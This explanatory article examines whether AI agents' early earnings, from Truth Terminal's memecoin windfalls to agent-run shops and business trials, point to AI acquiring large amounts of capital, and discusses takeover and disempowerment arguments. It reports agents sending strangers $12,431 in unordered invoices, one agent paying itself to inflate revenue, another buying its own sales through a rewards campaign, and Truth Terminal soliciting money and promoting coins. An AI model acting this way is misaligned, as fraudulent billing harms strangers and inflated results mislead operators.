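# Whether early AI agent earnings extrapolate to large-scale capital acquisition

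## What happened: AI agents and money, 2023 to 2026

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions over many steps with tools such as a web browser, an email account or a bank card. Since 2023 people have let such agents, and the simpler chatbots that came before them, decide how to use real money. A venture capitalist gave one of them $50,000 in bitcoin. A start-up put others in charge of a snack shop, a boutique and a café, and several groups have given an agent a few hundred or a few thousand dollars and told it to make more. One agent's holdings reached millions of dollars on paper, but most of the others lost money.

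The sums are small, and people are interested in them mostly because of what they might foreshadow. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, called its office snack shop a "good preliminary test of AI's ability to manage and acquire economic resources". Large-scale capital acquisition would mean an agent using the same ability to get and keep hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

### Agents and operators

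A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer wraps it in a program that supplies a goal and a list of tools, and then runs a loop. The model writes an action, the program carries it out and returns the result to the model as new text, and the model writes the next action. The loop can run for minutes or months. In IBM's *AI agents evolve rapidly, challenging human oversight*, Benjamin Lee, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, explains that an agent differs from a chatbot because the user gives it a broad goal instead of one prompt after another, and the agent plans how to reach it.

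In an experiment in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), the whole prompt was "Make as much money as you can, starting now." The tools took more effort to provide than the prompt. Each agent had an unlocked Mac mini, a checking account with $300, an email address and an account with the payment processor Stripe.

An operator had to open those accounts. The operator is the person or organisation that sets up an agent, pays for it and can stop it, and is usually not the company that made the model. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests whether AI can run businesses, operates Andon Market, a San Francisco shop whose agent, Luna, runs on Anthropic's Claude. Andon Labs' founders signed the lease. Luna picked the shop's staff, but they are formally employees of Andon Labs, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*.

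Agents vary greatly in how much they do without their operators, and people disagree about how to measure this. Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' chief executive, counts decisions, and says his shops have no human decision-makers, only humans who carry boxes and make coffee. An SFGate reporter who visited Andon Market, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), thought that people still had to rubber-stamp Luna's decisions. In the earliest episode, from 2023, GPT-4 was an adviser and hardly an agent. The artist Rhett Mankind asked it how to launch a cryptocurrency and promised to follow its steps himself, while his Twitter followers voted on any choices, Artnet News reported.

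Some agents, called personas, also have a public character and a following, usually on social media. The best known is Truth Terminal, a bot on X that posts jokes and odd philosophy. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, approves its posts and decides whom it interacts with, which is why IBM calls it semi-autonomous.

### Wallets and memecoins

A cryptocurrency is money recorded in a public ledger, the blockchain, which many computers maintain together without a bank in charge. A crypto wallet is a program or device that stores the secret key to an address in that ledger. Whoever has the key can move the coins at that address, because the network checks the key but not the identity of its user. Software can therefore use a wallet without the name and legal existence that a bank requires of a customer.

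Sending money to a wallet takes no permission either, so anyone who can see the address can do it. In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent about $50,000 of bitcoin to an address that Truth Terminal had tweeted, according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*. But an address in an agent's post does not show who has custody of the money, meaning control over the keys, accounts and legal title used to hold and move it. The agent, its operator or both may have the key.

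A memecoin is a cryptocurrency token with no product behind it, whose price follows attention. Making one is cheap, since websites such as Pump.fun handle the technical part, and Mankind began his with a budget of $69. Unlike a share in a company, a memecoin gives its owner no claim on future earnings, so it is worth what the next buyer will pay. A celebrity or a popular bot can multiply that price within days, and it can fall just as fast.

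(The word "token" has a second, unrelated meaning. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word that the model reads or writes. "Model costs" is the clearer name for that bill.)

### Revenue, profit and two kinds of value

Suppose an agent sells 100 posters at $5 each. Its revenue, what customers pay before costs, is $500. Printing, postage and advertising cost $400, which leaves $100. Profit is revenue minus all costs, including the $150 bill for the model, so the agent loses $50.

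A profit or loss figure means little unless one knows whether it includes model costs, which are easy to leave out and can be much larger than the other costs. The seven agents in the Bottleneck Labs experiment spent about $360 on real-world transactions and about $2,800 on model costs, so including model costs made the loss nearly nine times as large. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that model costs at Andon Labs' café match or exceed the day's revenue on many days.

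Revenue also has to come from a customer. One of the seven agents paid itself $5, which Bottleneck Labs rightly left out of the total. *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, also from Bottleneck Labs, describes an earlier experiment in which an agent set up a $99.50 campaign that rewarded testers for buying the app it was supposed to sell. Such purchases increase recorded sales but leave the business poorer.

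Suppose a stranger sends the poster-selling agent nine million units of a new memecoin. Many memecoins trade against a pool, a program that holds some coins and some money and swaps one for the other. If this coin's pool holds one million coins and $10,000, the price is the ratio of the two, one cent per coin. The agent's paper value, its holdings multiplied by the latest market price, is then $90,000.

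To see what the coins would fetch, one needs the pool's rule. A common rule keeps the product of the two amounts constant, so a seller who puts in *s* coins receives

*m* × *s* / (*c* + *s*)

dollars, where *c* is the number of coins in the pool and *m* the money in it, leaving fees aside. With nine million coins this gives $10,000 × 9/10, or $9,000. That is the realisable value, what the holdings would fetch if the agent actually sold them. It is a tenth of the paper value, and the sale would push the price down to a hundredth of a cent. However many coins the agent had, it could never take out more than the $10,000 in the pool. New buyers might arrive during the sale and add money. They might also notice that a large holder is selling and leave.

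The same gap affects market capitalisation, the figure usually given in headlines about memecoins. It is the latest price multiplied by the number of coins in existence. Mankind's coin, Turbo, started with 50 buyers who put in just over $7,000 in total, according to The Block's *Crypto performance art* (2023). Within weeks its market capitalisation was $77 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2023, *This artist just made a memecoin that skyrocketed to a $77 million*). That figure applied the high price paid for some coins to all the rest, and buyers had not put in $77 million.

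A coin's market capitalisation also does not belong to the agent that made the coin famous. In October 2024 Truth Terminal endorsed a memecoin called GOAT, whose market capitalisation then climbed to just under $300 million. That was about 600 times the value of the bot's own wallet, which held a little over $500,000 of crypto, according to Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* The news site index.vn later put the wallet at $40 million, six months after Andreessen's gift, but this is also a paper value.

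### Five ways money reaches agents

The largest figures have come from gifts and sudden rises in token prices, not from payment for goods or work. Andreessen's bitcoin was a gift. The rise in GOAT's price required an audience, but no product, stock or customers. A persona helps here because strangers are unlikely to send coins to an agent they have never heard of.

Researchers have most often had agents try to earn money by running a business. The agent decides what to sell, sets the price and looks for buyers, and the business bears the loss if buyers don't come. Anthropic's snack shop, Project Vend, worked this way, and so do Andon Market and the café. In the most recent trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench, three models invented fifteen online businesses. The products that sold were fairly mundane, and *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026)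 lists $338 of same-day funeral programmes and $316 of energy-code permit reports for builders among the sales.

In paid work, unlike in business, the client defines the job. The client and the agent agree a price, and the client pays on delivery, as with a human freelancer. The agent needs little capital and no stock, but it does need somebody willing to hire it. Some offers could count as either paid work or business. For example, one of the Bottleneck Labs agents offered to repair companies' landing pages within 48 hours. Its first 20 messages got no reply.

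Traders don't have to persuade customers, and software can reach many markets directly. But trading requires starting capital, and the gains depend on being right more often, or by a larger margin, than the people and programs on the other side. In autumn 2025, the firm Nof1 ran a contest called Alpha Arena, in which it gave six models $10,000 each to trade crypto derivatives.

The fifth way is to take money dishonestly, through theft, fraud, manipulation, or bills for work that nobody ordered. Agents can do this without anyone asking them to. Two of the Bottleneck Labs agents, told only to make money, sent strangers invoices totaling $12,431 after email providers had limited their outgoing messages. Bottleneck Labs voided all the invoices, so the agents collected nothing.

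Money from an operator belongs to none of the five. It is a stake rather than earnings, though it is often the most visible number in a story. The people testing the agents supplied the starting money in both of the following cases. Luna started with $100,000, and by September 2026 the shop's monitors showed $60,000. The MMM-Bench businesses started with $15,000 between them and took in $826.

### The main episodes

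| Date | Agent | Sum | Source of the money | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–May 2023 | GPT-4, as adviser on the memecoin Turbo | Just over $7,000 from the first buyers; $77 million market capitalisation | Buyers of the coin | Rhett Mankind carried out the steps |
| From July 2024 | Truth Terminal | $50,000 gift; over $500,000 on paper by October 2024, and later $40 million by index.vn's figure | Marc Andreessen; memecoin windfalls | Andy Ayrey approves the posts |
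| From spring 2025 | Claude, in Project Vend | About $1,000 to start, part of it lost in the first month | Anthropic's stake; office customers | Andon Labs restocked the shop |
| Autumn 2025 | Six models, in Alpha Arena | $10,000 stake each | Nof1's stake; crypto trading | Nof1 set the rules and funded the accounts |
| From April 2026 | Luna, at Andon Market in San Francisco | $100,000 to start, $60,000 left by September | Andon Labs' stake; shoppers | Clerks greet customers and restock |
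| From spring 2026 | Mona, at the Stockholm café | Fewer than ten purchases on most days; no profit by November | Café customers | Baristas make and serve the orders |
| Summer 2026 | Eight agents, in two Bottleneck Labs runs | $350 and then $2,100 to start; no revenue | Bottleneck Labs' stakes | Staff set up the accounts and halted two agents |
| November–December 2026 | Three models running 15 businesses, in MMM-Bench | $15,000 to start; $826 revenue; $2,742 loss before model costs | Andon Labs' stake; 12 sales | None under the rules, though one model filed 21 requests for help |

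These sums measure different things, so they cannot be plotted as a single trend and extended. The $77 million is the price of Turbo's coin multiplied by its supply, the $100,000 is a stake, and the $826 is what customers paid. Ranking the episodes by size would also put the weakest model near the top. Turbo's market capitalisation was more than 90,000 times the combined revenue of the fifteen MMM-Bench businesses, which far more capable models built three and a half years later.

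Even so, in each episode real people decided whether to part with money when dealing with an AI system. Some gave freely to a bot that amused them, and most who saw an agent's advertisement bought nothing. How much can we infer from such sums about much larger ones?

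## Two readings of the episodes and what each predicts

On the ready-capital reading, the episodes show that money flows easily to AI agents and will flow in larger sums. On the ceiling reading, they show lasting limits on what agents can earn and keep. The disagreement is partly about how good the models will become, and partly about what buyers, banks, rivals and operators will do, since they all affect where money goes.

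### Why large sums might follow

The best-known argument on the ready-capital side treats money as one step in a longer chain of events. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI much smarter than people would kill everyone if a company built it with anything like present methods. According to its online *Resources for Chapter 6*, the book also answers the objection that a program can't do much from inside a computer.

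One option for an AI is to pay people to act for it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who condenses the book in his *Book Review* (2025), writes that an AI could make the money in many ways, "including Truth Terminal as an existence proof", and puts the nominal value of the bot's wallet at $51 million. He also adds his own views, so the Truth Terminal example may be his rather than the book's.

An existence proof shows that at least one example of something exists, but not how common such examples are. Truth Terminal is a reasonable counterexample to the claim that no AI could ever attract money, but it is much weaker evidence about what the next thousand agents will earn. One example may be enough for an argument about superintelligence, since a very capable AI could try many ways of making money and would need only one of them to work.

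Marc Andreessen, Truth Terminal's first big donor, expects more. He and his business partner Ben Horowitz discussed the bot on their podcast, and the episode's page, *Truth Terminal* (2024), presents the story as a sign of the potential of "community-driven systems". According to the transcript in ChainCatcher's *a16z Talks GOAT* (2024), Andreessen imagined one bot that raises money for a film and hires the actors, and another that studies energy data, works out that a $500,000 solar installation in some part of North Carolina would be profitable, and finds investors online.

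The solar project would go well beyond anything in the episodes, because investors in solar panels expect a return, while Andreessen's $50,000 was an unconditional grant. Investors would have to trust the bot's forecast, and somebody would have to answer to them if it were wrong. Andreessen and Horowitz's firm invests in cryptocurrency projects, so they have a financial interest in people believing such a project is possible.

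Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, had proposed a test of whether an AI could make money, and wrote that passing it would be a "seismic moment for the world economy". By October 2024, according to the Daily Dot, some people believed that Truth Terminal's growing wallet showed that this moment had come. The Daily Dot also compared the bot to a preacher collecting donations, which rather undermines that belief, because collecting donations takes different skills from running a business.

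In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz gives a more serious version of the ready-capital reading that doesn't depend on generous strangers. He expects people who hand more decisions to AIs to beat those who hand over fewer, so that competition pushes everyone to give AIs control over more real resources. Agents would then not have to earn their first million, because their operators would put them in charge of existing money, as Andon Labs did on a small scale when it gave Luna $100,000. The poor results so far count against this if operators care about results, and they presumably do, since a company whose agent loses 40% of its stake has a reason to stop.

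### Why they might not

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the natural source for the ceiling reading. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal without acting on their own behalf, and view it as a tool that people can and should keep control of. They expect its large economic effects to take decades, because inventing a method, building a product on it and getting people to adopt the product each take time.

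Their essay is about the whole economy, so applying it to agents' earnings takes an inference, though a simple one. A model may be able to run a shop years before landlords will sign a lease with it. In slides that share the essay's title, Narayanan lists "speed limits" at every stage. One is the gap between capability (what a model can do at its best) and reliability (how consistently it does it). Others are laws, norms and the slow reorganisation of companies. He notes that when about 40% of American adults used generative AI, they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

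Narayanan also argues that "most tasks aren't like chess". People are limited in chess by computation, so a machine that computes more will win, whereas in medical research they are limited by missing knowledge, which somebody has to get from the world. Selling seems at least partly like medical research. However clever an agent is, it can't fully work out from its training data whether builders in one state will pay for a permit report this month. It has to offer the report and wait for their answers, which a faster model doesn't speed up.

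Andreessen's account of his grant to Truth Terminal supports this reading. According to ChainCatcher, he said that in practice he was sending money to Andy Ayrey. If the same is true of most of the large sums, the episodes are mainly cases of people giving money to other people through an entertaining bot.

"Ceiling" is slightly too strong a word for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They expect slow change and eventually large effects, which is closer to a ceiling that rises over decades. They more firmly reject the idea of AI as an independent actor that accumulates things for itself.

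Both camps have drawn direct replies, though these concern AI in general more than agents' finances. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that benchmarks can mislead, that reliability lags behind capability, and that adoption is slow where safety matters. It disputes their conclusion, arguing that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did. If so, the history of electricity is a poor guide to how fast AI will be adopted. But this gives no reason to expect agents, rather than their owners, to end up with the money.

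A comment on another LessWrong post, *Contra Collier on IABIED*, apparently written by the critic Clara Collier herself, calls taking over the world a "two-place function". She means that no particular level of intelligence is enough for it, because the outcome also depends on how people and other AIs respond. An agent's income likewise depends on both the agent and whoever might pay it, so a forecast has to cover both.

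### What an extrapolation needs

A simple formula separates the two. An agent may have several channels of income, such as gifts, sales, freelance jobs and trades. Its expected net gain *G* is the sum over these channels, minus costs:

*G* = Σ (*n* × *p* × *v* × *k*) − *C*

In each channel, *n* is the number of opportunities, *p* the chance that one succeeds, *v* the value of a success, and *k* the share the agent keeps after its operator's cut, platform fees and taxes. *C* is the total cost, including model costs and money lost on failed attempts.

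Suppose an agent writes to 1,000 companies and offers to repair their websites for $400 each. If 0.5% accept, it gets five jobs and $2,000 of revenue. It keeps 80%, or $1,600, and spends $1,000, so it gains $600.

Suppose a much better model takes over. Neither *p* nor *k* can exceed 1, so even if every company says yes and the agent keeps every dollar, it receives $400,000, or 250 times the original $1,600. To receive $400 million, it would also need a market a thousand times larger, with more customers, more valuable jobs, or both.

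Each factor responds differently to better models:

- **Opportunities (*n*).** An agent can work all night and run as many copies of itself as its budget allows, so the number of offers it could make is enormous. But email providers, marketplaces and advertising platforms decide how many it may send. Two of the Bottleneck Labs agents ran into such limits while they were still small.
- **Chance of success (*p*).** Better products and fewer mistakes raise it. A buyer may still prefer a seller with a reputation, or one whom a court can reach. Rivals matter too, because a company that gets a thousand good offers to repair its website will accept at most one.
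- **Value (*v*).** Better models can do more valuable work, but they can also make that work cheap. If the customer has the same model, the customer can do the job for little more than the model costs, and the price will tend to fall towards that. What pays is being ahead of other people's models, and a general improvement leaves nobody ahead.
- **Share kept (*k*).** Contracts, property law and the operator's wishes largely determine this. *Extreme power concentration*, another LessWrong post, argues that as capital replaces labour, control over AI labour goes to the people who hold the capital. Agents might then produce billions and keep nothing.
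- **Costs (*C*).** Better models may need fewer attempts, and the price of running a model of given ability can fall. Rent does not, and advertising gets more expensive when many agents bid for the same space.

The ready-capital reading is therefore most plausible for *n*, *p* and some of the costs, and the ceiling reading for *k*, and for *v* wherever everyone has similar models. Both readings could well be right about different factors.

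### Income with and without a cap

How an agent's income changes with its capital matters as much as the size of that income. Returns on lending or trading are roughly proportional to the money invested, at least as long as the sums are small compared with the market. An agent that gains 10% on $1,000 might also gain 10% on $10,000. A café's sales, by contrast, are limited by its number of customers and don't rise just because the owner has more money in the bank.

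Suppose an agent starts with $10,000 and doubles its money every year. It has $160,000 after four years, $10.2 million after ten and $164 million after fourteen. A second agent starts with the same amount and growth rate, but its market can't yield more than $100,000 of profit a year. It also has $160,000 after four years, but only $760,000 after ten and $1.16 million after fourteen.

The two records are identical for four years, so someone who saw only those years couldn't tell which future would follow. The real record of agents' earnings is shorter and messier. A cap doesn't have to be permanent, since an agent with one profitable shop could open a second. But each new shop needs its own customers, staff and premises, so growth depends on how fast the agent can get them.

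Gifts follow neither pattern. The Information reported that GOAT passed $500 million in value within ten days, but that increase did not come from Truth Terminal investing its $50,000 gift. There is therefore no reason to expect that a larger gift would have produced a proportionally larger increase.

### Which cases people hear about

Most people know the episodes from the news, and journalists have little reason to cover a bot that nobody sends money to. *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (Walker, 2025) begins with an AI that made millions within a year, which is a good opening because such earnings are so unusual.

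Selective coverage can greatly distort a reader's impression. Suppose 10,000 people each give an agent a wallet and a social media account, and ten of the agents get rich. Journalists cover nine of those ten and ten of the 9,990 failures. Nearly half of the nineteen stories a reader sees are then about successes, although the true success rate is one in a thousand.

The episodes certainly leave out many failed memecoins. According to ChainCatcher, Andreessen said on the podcast that people were creating thousands of new memecoins every day. Even 2,000 a day is about 730,000 a year, so it is not very surprising that one of them suited a popular bot and rose sharply in value. Any estimate of the chance that an agent's favourite coin will make the agent rich would also have to include the coins and bots that failed.

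Announcements cause a similar problem. The newsletter *Welcome to February 18, 2026* (2026) reported the launch of Conway Research's "Automaton", which the company calls the first AI that earns its own existence. The item lists the agent's activities, from trading on prediction markets to cold-calling businesses, but gives no earnings figure. The Automaton runs only while it is solvent. If many people started such agents, nearly all of those still running a year later would look like good earners, because the others would have shut down.

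Selection can also hide successes. Someone whose agent finds a profitable trade or an unserved market has good reason to keep quiet, since publicity would attract imitators. Public experiments also tend to use small stakes and short periods. So the published record may overrepresent spectacular windfalls and amusing failures, and leave out modest, steady profits. Trials avoid much of this bias when researchers announce the number of attempts beforehand and publish all the results.

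### What fifteen failures can show

MMM-Bench includes fifteen businesses. If none of them made a profit after model costs, that would be only weak evidence that agents can't run profitable businesses, because the sample is so small.

Let *q* be the true chance that a business of this kind makes a profit. If the fifteen are independent, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *q*)^15. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which this chance is exactly 5%:

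*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18

Fifteen failures in fifteen attempts are consistent with a success rate of zero and barely consistent with one of 18%. At 18%, an operator who started 1,000 businesses would have about 180 profitable ones. If the true rate were 1%, an operator would need to start 299 businesses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one succeed.

Even the 18% upper bound is too low, because the businesses were not independent. The same three models ran all of them, at the same time and with the same operator. If each model's businesses succeed or fail together, there are only three observations, and the bound rises to 63%. If a shared cause such as too little time made all fifteen fail, there is only one observation, and the bound rises to 95%, which rules out almost nothing.

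The trial lasted 77 hours, which may well have limited profits, since plenty of sound businesses make none in their first three days. The bound applies only to profit within 77 hours, for those models with those tools. A fair comparison would give people about $1,000 each and the same 77 hours, and they might not do much better.

The calculation also leaves out how much a successful business would make, which can't be estimated from fifteen failures. Before model costs, the businesses lost about $183 each on average. To cover the failures, a successful business would have to make about $830 at a success rate of 18%, or about $18,000 at 1%. Venture capitalists accept many failures because a few companies pay for the rest, and an operator with thousands of cheap agents could try the same thing.

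### What would favour each reading

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run an AI start-up, object that Yudkowsky and Soares' book lacks evidence, and their title calls such arguments "unfalsifiable". Both readings of the money episodes can be unfalsifiable too. One side can always say that a café failed because the model was too weak, and the other can always say that the operator secretly did the work behind a success. It helps to settle in advance which observations would support each reading.

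| Question | Would favour the ready-capital reading | Would favour the ceiling reading |
|---|---|---|
| Do agent-run businesses make a profit after model costs? | The profitable share rises with each generation of models, in trials that publish every attempt | The share barely moves while the models' test scores keep rising |
| Who are the customers? | Strangers who know nothing of the experiment buy, and come back | Most buyers know the operator or are curious about AI |
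| What does a larger stake do? | An agent that gains 20% on $10,000 also gains about 20% on $1 million | The gain in dollars stays about the same |
| Do windfalls recur? | New agents keep receiving gifts and sell them for cash | A few early personas got most of the money, much of it only on paper |
| Do people invest in agents' projects? | Investors fund an agent's plan, as Andreessen imagines, and get a return | Investors back only the people and companies behind the agents |
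| Does an advantage last? | Profits survive after rivals get the same model | Prices fall to little more than the model costs |
| Who controls the money? | Agents hold and spend large sums without anyone's approval | A person or company can freeze every large account |

The question about larger stakes would be among the easiest to test. An operator with a profitable agent could give identical copies $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million and compare the gains after a year. The question about control is harder to test, because outsiders can't tell whether an operator who never intervenes would be able to.

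Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to take decades, so two or three more years of small profits would fit their view but hardly confirm it. Further failures by ordinary agents would also do little to weaken Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, which is about a far more capable AI. Those failures would be stronger evidence against Andreessen's hopes, which don't depend on superintelligence.

Growth in AI companies' own sales would favour neither reading, since customers pay them for a tool. If agents came to run thousands of profitable businesses while their owners collected all the profit, that wouldn't settle much either. Andreessen could say that capital had flowed to AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor could say that people had kept control of it.

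## How Truth Terminal turned attention into money

Truth Terminal has brought in more money than any other agent in these episodes, without selling a product. People sent it coins because other people were paying attention to it. The episode ran from March 2024, when Andy Ayrey began the experiment behind the bot, to January 2025, when he sold a large part of its holdings.

### The bot and its first $50,000

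Ayrey, an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, started by letting two copies of Claude 3 Opus talk to each other and publishing the results as "Infinite Backrooms". The conversations often turned to Goatse, a crude shock image from the 1990s internet. In April, he published a mock-academic paper, co-authored with Claude, about the religion the models had built around Goatse, according to Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*.

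Ayrey then made Truth Terminal, also known as Terminal of Truths, by retraining Llama 70B, a model that anyone can download and modify. He wanted a copy of himself that would keep talking to Claude. But Pirate Wires' *Slop World* recounts that a mistake in his code filled the training data with things he had said that made Claude refuse. The copy was much cruder and more attention-seeking than Ayrey.

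Truth Terminal began posting on X in June 2024. It often wrote about "memetic fitness", which the Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* explains as the ability of ideas to spread through a culture. The Information reported that the bot had only a few dozen followers before Marc Andreessen found it.

Andreessen joked with the bot in public, and on 8 July he tweeted "FREE @truth_terminal". The bot asked him for money, including $10,000 to $15,000 for "ai tunings" and $20,000 to $30,000 for financial security "in case I get locked up", according to Squiffs' *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin*. It also pitched a future token that only people who had interacted with the bot enough could buy. Andreessen sent the $50,000 in bitcoin by 9 July. Olatunji's *Autonomous AI Bot ‘Truth Terminal’ Made Over $500K from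 $20K Investment* reports that he later said he had no role in GOAT and owned none of it.

The gift probably mattered more for the audience it brought than for the money. Andreessen's posts sent people to the bot, and the promised token gave them a reason to stay. Squiffs reports that users were "farming" interactions with it, presumably to qualify for the token, though this died down over the summer. The Daily Dot quoted a conversation in which the bot gave its follower count after the grant as 8,500. By late October it had 113,000 followers.

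### How the coin rose

On 10 October 2024 an anonymous user of Pump.fun created Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, a coin named after one of the bot's tweets. Neither Ayrey nor the bot made the coin. Its market capitalisation at launch was about $4,000.

Anyone who had bought GOAT now had a reason to get the bot to talk about it, and traders tried to do so. The bot soon posted "I endorse the $GOAT token on Solana" (Solana is the blockchain that GOAT runs on), and GOAT's market capitalisation reached $19 million. A language model continues the text in front of it, and Truth Terminal was reading a stream of replies about coins, so it could promote GOAT without a plan. Ayrey complained that "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling", meaning that every likely continuation of the bot's text would promote a coin.

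A user also asked the bot for a Solana address so that people could send it coins, and it posted one. It received about 1.93 million GOAT, or 0.19% of the one billion supply. The gift may have cost the giver very little, since the coins were worth about $8 at the launch price. At a market capitalisation of $19 million, they were worth about $37,000.

Olatunji gives a different account, in which the bot received a fake GOAT coin and sold it for $20,000 of the real one, which then grew to $500,000. That would make the bot a successful trader. But it could not sign transactions, as Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding* points out, so if the swap happened, a person made it.

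Some people who see the bot's post guess that many others will see it too, so they buy GOAT hoping to sell it to them. Their purchases raise the price. The higher price becomes news and attracts more people, and everyone who already owns the coin has a reason to spread the news. Software speeds this up. *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent Millionaire* (Lazar, 2024) describes swarms of automated accounts on X that look for popular memes and promote coins based on them.

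Part of GOAT's appeal was the idea that an AI was behind it. In the week after the launch, a false claim spread that the bot had created the token, and Protos corrected the claim. Then on 20 October the bot misspelled "groups" as "grouops". Some holders decided that only a human would make such a mistake, and the price fell by nearly 60%, to $0.21, according to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*. Language models can also make spelling mistakes, and Ayrey explained that the bot's spelling got worse the longer it read Twitter. The price recovered within days.

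GOAT peaked at $1.36 on 17 November 2024, according to CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus*. A month later Fortune (2024) described it as "old news", and it has since fallen about 99% from its peak. The table also includes earlier prices from Arkham's *Terminal Of Truths* (2024) and later ones from MarketBeat and CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus*. The last column shows the value of the bot's original 1.93 million coins at each price.

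| Date | Price of one GOAT | Market capitalisation | Paper value of 1.93 million GOAT | Source of the price or market value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | $0.33 | Over $300 million | $635,000 | Arkham |
| 20 October 2024 | $0.52 | About $520 million | $1.0 million | Lazar |
| 21 October 2024 | $0.21 | About $210 million | $405,000 | The Defiant |
| 25 October 2024 | $0.70 | About $700 million | $1.35 million | Lazar |
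| 17 November 2024 | $1.36 | About $1.36 billion | $2.6 million | CoinMarketCap |
| 19 December 2024 | $0.51 | $510 million | $980,000 | Fortune |
| 4 September 2025 | $0.08 | $78.5 million | $150,000 | MarketBeat |
| 2026, two different days | $0.014 and $0.019 | $14.1 million and $18.9 million | $27,000 and $36,000 | CoinGecko and CoinMarketCap |

So the coins that made the bot famous as a millionaire would now be worth less than the gift from Andreessen.

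### One million dollars or forty

Some reports put the bot's wealth at about $1 million and others at about $40 million. Both are roughly right. The bot's GOAT alone was worth about $1 million on 20 October 2024, and everything in its wallet was worth about $40 million some three months later, when GOAT was a small part of the total.

Most of the rest came from people promoting other coins. Blockworks compares the wallet to a billboard. Traders were watching it, so anyone with a coin to sell could get it noticed by sending some to the address. Less than two weeks after GOAT's launch, the wallet contained more than 300 kinds of token, most with no real value.

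The strangest case was SCOOP. Fans searching the logs of the original Claude conversations found an outline for a memecoin of that name, in which the speaker wanted to own half the supply. Somebody promptly created the coin and sent that half to Truth Terminal. One morning those tokens were worth over $7 million on paper, far more than the bot's GOAT holdings, but later that day their value fell to $4.4 million.

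Producing numbers like these takes almost no money. If someone creates a billion coins, sends half to a famous bot and sells one to a friend for a cent, the bot's coins are worth $5 million at the latest market price.

According to Vasileva in *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal*, the wallet held more than 500 kinds of token by 23 January 2025, with a paper value of $43 million. One obscure token, BORI, accounted for over $25 million of this, and another $7.4 million was in Fartcoin, a memecoin whose name also came from Ayrey's AI experiments. Index.vn gives a similar total of about $40 million, with only $1.5 million of it in GOAT. It dates this total to April 2024, which can't be right because GOAT didn't exist until October. The total fits January 2025 much better.

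(Index.vn also reports that GOAT peaked at $2.5 billion in January 2025. That was almost certainly Fartcoin, which has a supply of one billion and reached $2.48 that month, as DEXTools' *What Is Fartcoin?* (2026) records.)

The wallet's peak value was probably higher than $43 million. Ayrey had sold 15 million Fartcoin two days earlier, which would have added about $22 million at the 23 January price of $1.45. This suggests the wallet was worth around $65 million on paper just before the sale, and perhaps more when Fartcoin was at its height. Its value today would depend on the prices of hundreds of obscure coins, some of which may no longer trade, but GOAT's fall suggests the total has dropped. Vasileva put the wallet's GOAT at around 0.5% of the supply in January 2025, after Ayrey had planned to buy more. If the wallet still holds that share, its GOAT is worth between $70,000 and $95,000.

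### What the coins would fetch

How much of this could anyone have spent? The answer depends on how much money is waiting on the other side of the trade.

If a pool held 8.33 million tokens and $5 million, the price would be $0.60 per token, and a holder's 10 million tokens would have a paper value of $6 million.

By the same constant-product formula as in the poster-selling example, selling all 10 million would bring in, in millions of dollars:

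5 × 10 / (8.33 + 10) ≈ 2.73

That is 45% of the paper value. The pool now holds 18.33 million tokens and $2.27 million, and the price has fallen 79% to about 12.4 cents.

The loss depends on the size of the sale relative to the pool:

| Tokens sold | Paper value | Money received | Share of paper value | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $0.6 million | $0.54 million | 89% | 20% |
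| 5 million | $3 million | $1.88 million | 63% | 61% |
| 10 million | $6 million | $2.73 million | 45% | 79% |
| 100 million | $60 million | $4.62 million | 8% | 99% |

Selling in small batches doesn't help by itself. If the holder sells one million tokens at a time, the first batch brings in $536,000 and the tenth only $131,000, and the total is the same $2.73 million as a single sale would bring in. Selling slowly raises more only if new buyers put money into the pool between batches.

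The same rule explains why the price rose so fast. Spending $1 million in this pool raises the price by 44%, to about 86 cents. If a billion of these tokens exist, that $1 million raises their market capitalisation by about $264 million, from $600 million to about $864 million.

Several exchanges list GOAT, so its market is bigger than one pool, but the wider market has the same problem. In 2026, CoinMarketCap put GOAT's liquidity, roughly the value held in trading pools, at 7.64% of its market capitalisation, or about $1.4 million against $18.9 million. Some of that $1.4 million may itself be GOAT.

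By this standard, the bot could probably have sold its first million dollars' worth of tokens for most of their paper value. In the invented pool, 1.93 million tokens would fetch about 81% of their paper value, and by late October 2024 the real market for GOAT was probably deeper. Lazar thought at the time that the bot could get "a good chunk" of the value without moving the price much. The $43 million would have been harder to turn into cash. More than half of it was in BORI, and Vasileva writes that the donated tokens could not be readily sold "without essentially killing the projects".

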